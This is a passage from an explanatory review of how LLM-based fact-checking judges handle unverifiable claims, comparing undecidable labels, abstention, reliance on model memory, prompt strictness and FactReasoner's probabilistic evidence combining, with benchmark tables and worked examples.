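These errors are false positives, so the test doesn't measure how often reading a page would stop a judge from rejecting a true claim. A model that relies on its memory of the old club may also reject a true claim about the new one. But sports transfers are an easy case, because the player's current club is usually in the first line of the Wikipedia page, whereas a new warning on a drug label can be deep in a long document. The researchers also supplied the right page, which a judge would normally have to find.

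Opening pages only when the snippets don't settle a claim would require less reading than always opening them. If a judge accepts 70% of claims from snippets, it needs to open pages only for the other 30%, which include all its false negatives. This approach would leave false positives uncorrected, because the judge would never open pages for claims it had accepted from snippets.

### A label for undecided claims

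When the web doesn't settle a claim, reading more doesn't help, and a judge with only two labels has to reject the claim. VERIFY, the judge in *FactBench*, has a third label, "undecidable", for claims on which the evidence is inconclusive. This label covers claims that are ambiguous, lack context or can't be confirmed by searching.

Two annotators checked 570 claims that VERIFY had labelled undecidable, and found that 57% were true. The share depended on the model that had written the answer:

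| Model | Share of undecidable claims that were true |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51% |

The new label therefore keeps many true claims from being called false. But it doesn't change factual precision, which counts only supported claims as successes. *FactBench* also defines a separate hallucination score:

H = (U + 0.5D) / √V,

where U is the number of unsupported claims, D the number of undecidable ones and V the number of claims checked. An undecidable claim costs half as much as an unsupported one. That is about right for Llama 3.1 405B, since 49% of its undecidable claims weren't true. For GPT-4o the figure was only 32%, so the same penalty is too high.

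VERIFY's stronger correlation with human judgements came mainly from claims that people had not found to be factual. Factcheck-GPT can still be more accurate on individual claims, because correlation ignores errors that affect all answers in the same proportion. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true claims and no false ones. Answers that are 50%, 70% and 90% true would score 40%, 56% and 72%. These scores would correlate perfectly with the truth, although all of them are too low. A judge with a high correlation is therefore useful for ranking answers, but it may still reject many true claims.

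Another option is to leave undecided claims out of the score, but a model could then raise its score by making vague statements that nobody can check. In *FactBench*, for example, VERIFY accepted the claim that a book was a guide to the basics of the Debian operating system, but found it undecidable whether the book was "a solid foundation" for understanding them.

Reporting a range avoids having to choose whether undecided claims count as true or false. The lower end counts them all as false and the upper end counts them all as true, which gives 67% to 100% for the footbridge reply. In the benchmark by Wan and colleagues, annotators judged 76% of claims to be supported and found too little evidence for another 9%, so the range would be 76% to 85%. A wide range means that the score depends heavily on what the search missed.

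Allowing an undecided verdict works only if the judge can distinguish a contradicted claim from one that lacks evidence, which models don't do very reliably. When Wang and colleagues scored "refuted" and "not enough information" as separate labels, VeriScore's average recall across the labels fell from 0.74 to 0.52 on the sentences it shared with FaStfact. Guessing would score 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three, so part of the drop comes from the harder task.

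### Abstaining instead of guessing

A judge can also withhold a verdict when its confidence is low. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested this on answers to medical questions. Its system checks related clauses as a group so that, for example, a laboratory value stays with the range that makes it normal or abnormal. GPT-5.4 searches Google and the medical database PubMed for up to five rounds, then answers "true", "false" or "abstain" and states its confidence. If it reaches no confident verdict, a final prompt steers it towards abstaining.

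The table shows results for the 431 groups in the test set. The F1 score is for false statements, so it falls when the judge calls a true statement false or when it misses a false one.

| Method | Groups with a verdict | F1 on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from memory | 100% | 0.491 |
| Search, without a strict confidence threshold | 97% | 0.497 |
| Search, confidence of at least 0.85 | 83% | 0.504 |
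| Search, confidence of at least 0.90 | 61% | 0.552 |

Allowing GPT-5.4 to abstain made little difference, because it abstained on only about 3% of the groups. The score rose clearly only when the researchers also discarded every verdict with confidence below 0.90, which left about 168 of the 431 groups without a verdict. The judge didn't assess those groups any better, and they were probably harder than average.

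Even the best score was low. If precision and recall were both 0.552, 45% of the statements the judge called false would be true. Iqbal and colleagues conclude that abstaining trades coverage for accuracy and doesn't improve results when the judge has to decide on everything. The trade may suit a doctor who can review the undecided statements, but an automatic score that leaves them out would cover only the part of an answer that was easy to check.

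In a preliminary check by Walters and colleagues, requiring Luna to end its reply with a fixed answer line lowered its acceptance of false claims by 17.5 percentage points. Most of the study's answer lines offered "cannot verify" as an option, but the requirement also changed how the model wrote its answer, so the option may not have caused the drop.

A label for undecided claims also makes it easier for judges to abstain when they shouldn't. Pavlíček and colleagues found that judges sometimes withheld a verdict even when they had complete evidence.

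### Falling back on the model's own knowledge

When Factcheck-GPT finds no evidence, it relies on its model's memory instead of abstaining. It can therefore accept a true claim that the snippets don't mention, which may help explain why it was more accurate than VERIFY.

But a judge that relies on memory can also accept false claims. One answer in *FactBench* described LLaMA, a family of language models, as a tool that supports models from Google and Microsoft, and "Prompt Engineering" as a platform. Factcheck-GPT accepted both claims. VERIFY rejected them, because LLaMA doesn't connect to those companies' models and prompt engineering is a method, not a product. A judge trained on much the same text as the model it checks may share that model's mistakes.

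FaStfact's model labels each claim from memory while extracting it from the answer. FaStfact keeps the label if it is definite and the model assigned it a high enough probability, and otherwise searches for evidence. This prevents bad snippets from overturning confident, correct labels, but it also means that confident mistakes are never checked against evidence.

The danger is greatest for recent events. Without searching, Luna correctly answered only 24 of 103 questions about the changed facts that Walters and colleagues collected. FIRE has the same weakness because it also skips the search when its model is confident.

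Using memory only for uncertain cases doesn't reliably help either. Iqbal and colleagues tried a version of their medical judge that used a single answer from memory whenever the evidence left it unsure. This improved results on the development data but not on the test set.

### Asking for less strictness

In the test of FIRE described earlier, the "less strict" prompt slightly lowered recall on true claims. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the result gives no reason to think that a general request for leniency makes a judge reject fewer true claims.

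The detailed rules in a prompt seem to matter more. In *FactReasoner*, Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B the same claims and Wikipedia passages with the prompts of three different judges. The claims came from 157 biographies. On average, each biography had 31 claims, and human annotators had found support for 20 of them.

| Prompt | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided | F1 |
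|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 19 | 12, including undecided | no such label | 0.73 |
| VERIFY | 15 | 1 | 14 | 0.73 |
| VeriScore | 12 | 0 | 18 | 0.64 |

Given the same evidence, the model accepted an average of seven more claims per biography with FActScore's simple prompt than with VeriScore's. If F1 refers to the supported label, these averages imply that about four of those seven acceptances were correct and three were wrong. A looser prompt can therefore reduce false negatives considerably, but nearly half of the additional acceptances may be wrong.

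The annotators for these biographies could use only the Wikipedia pages assigned to them. Some of the extra claims accepted may therefore be true but missing from those pages.

### Treating evidence as probabilities

FactReasoner, a judge proposed by Marinescu and colleagues, calculates the probability that a claim is true instead of asking a model to read all the evidence and choose a label. It starts by giving each claim a 50% probability of being true and each retrieved passage a 99% probability. A model then decides whether a passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated, and estimates how likely that relationship is. FactReasoner combines the results using standard probability calculations and accepts the claim if its final probability is above 50%.

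For example, suppose one passage supports a claim with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9. The claim's probability falls to 32%. If a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 59% and FactReasoner accepts the claim.

An unrelated passage has no effect. A claim that no passage supports or contradicts stays at 50%, whether the search returned one snippet or fifteen, so the judge doesn't treat additional unrelated snippets as more evidence against the claim. The claim still doesn't count as supported, because 50% isn't above the threshold.

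Copies of a relevant passage, however, do change a claim's probability. By the same formulas, one supporting passage with a strength of 0.8 raises the probability to about 80%, and counting it twice raises it to 94%. The second and third versions of FactReasoner therefore remove duplicate passages, but they would still count the same information twice if two websites reported it in different words.

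The third version also checks how the passages relate to one another and can mark two as equivalent, but that doesn't solve the problem. The calculation still gives 94% when the two supporting passages have an equivalence of 0.9. The link makes the passages more likely to be true or false together, but each still adds its full weight to the claim. This matters in practice because most of the relationships FactReasoner found between passages were equivalences.

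The largest improvement came from sharing evidence between claims. The first version compares each claim only with the passages retrieved for it, while the second uses the passages retrieved for every claim in the answer. With Llama 3.1 70B, sharing evidence raised the number of supported claims per biography from 13 to 19 and lowered the number of undecided ones from 16 to 9. F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.83. In the footbridge example, a search about Ana Torvik's career might return the opening year that the search about the bridge had missed.

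FactReasoner's probabilities seem to have contributed little. When it judged each claim using only that claim's own passages, it did about as well as the FActScore and VERIFY prompts. Marinescu and colleagues did not give those judges the passages shared across claims, so an ordinary judge might gain as much from them as FactReasoner did.

Sharing evidence between claims requires many more model calls. With 31 claims and three passages for each, an ordinary judge makes 31 calls and the first version of FactReasoner makes 93. The second version makes up to 2,883, depending on how many passages are duplicates, and the third makes up to about 11,500.

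Sharing passages also gives a weak model more chances to make mistakes. When Marinescu and colleagues used a smaller, older type of model to judge the relationships, sharing passages raised the number of contradicted claims per biography from 5 to 16. F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.53, and the number of claims FactReasoner marked as supported fell from 12 to 10 per biography.
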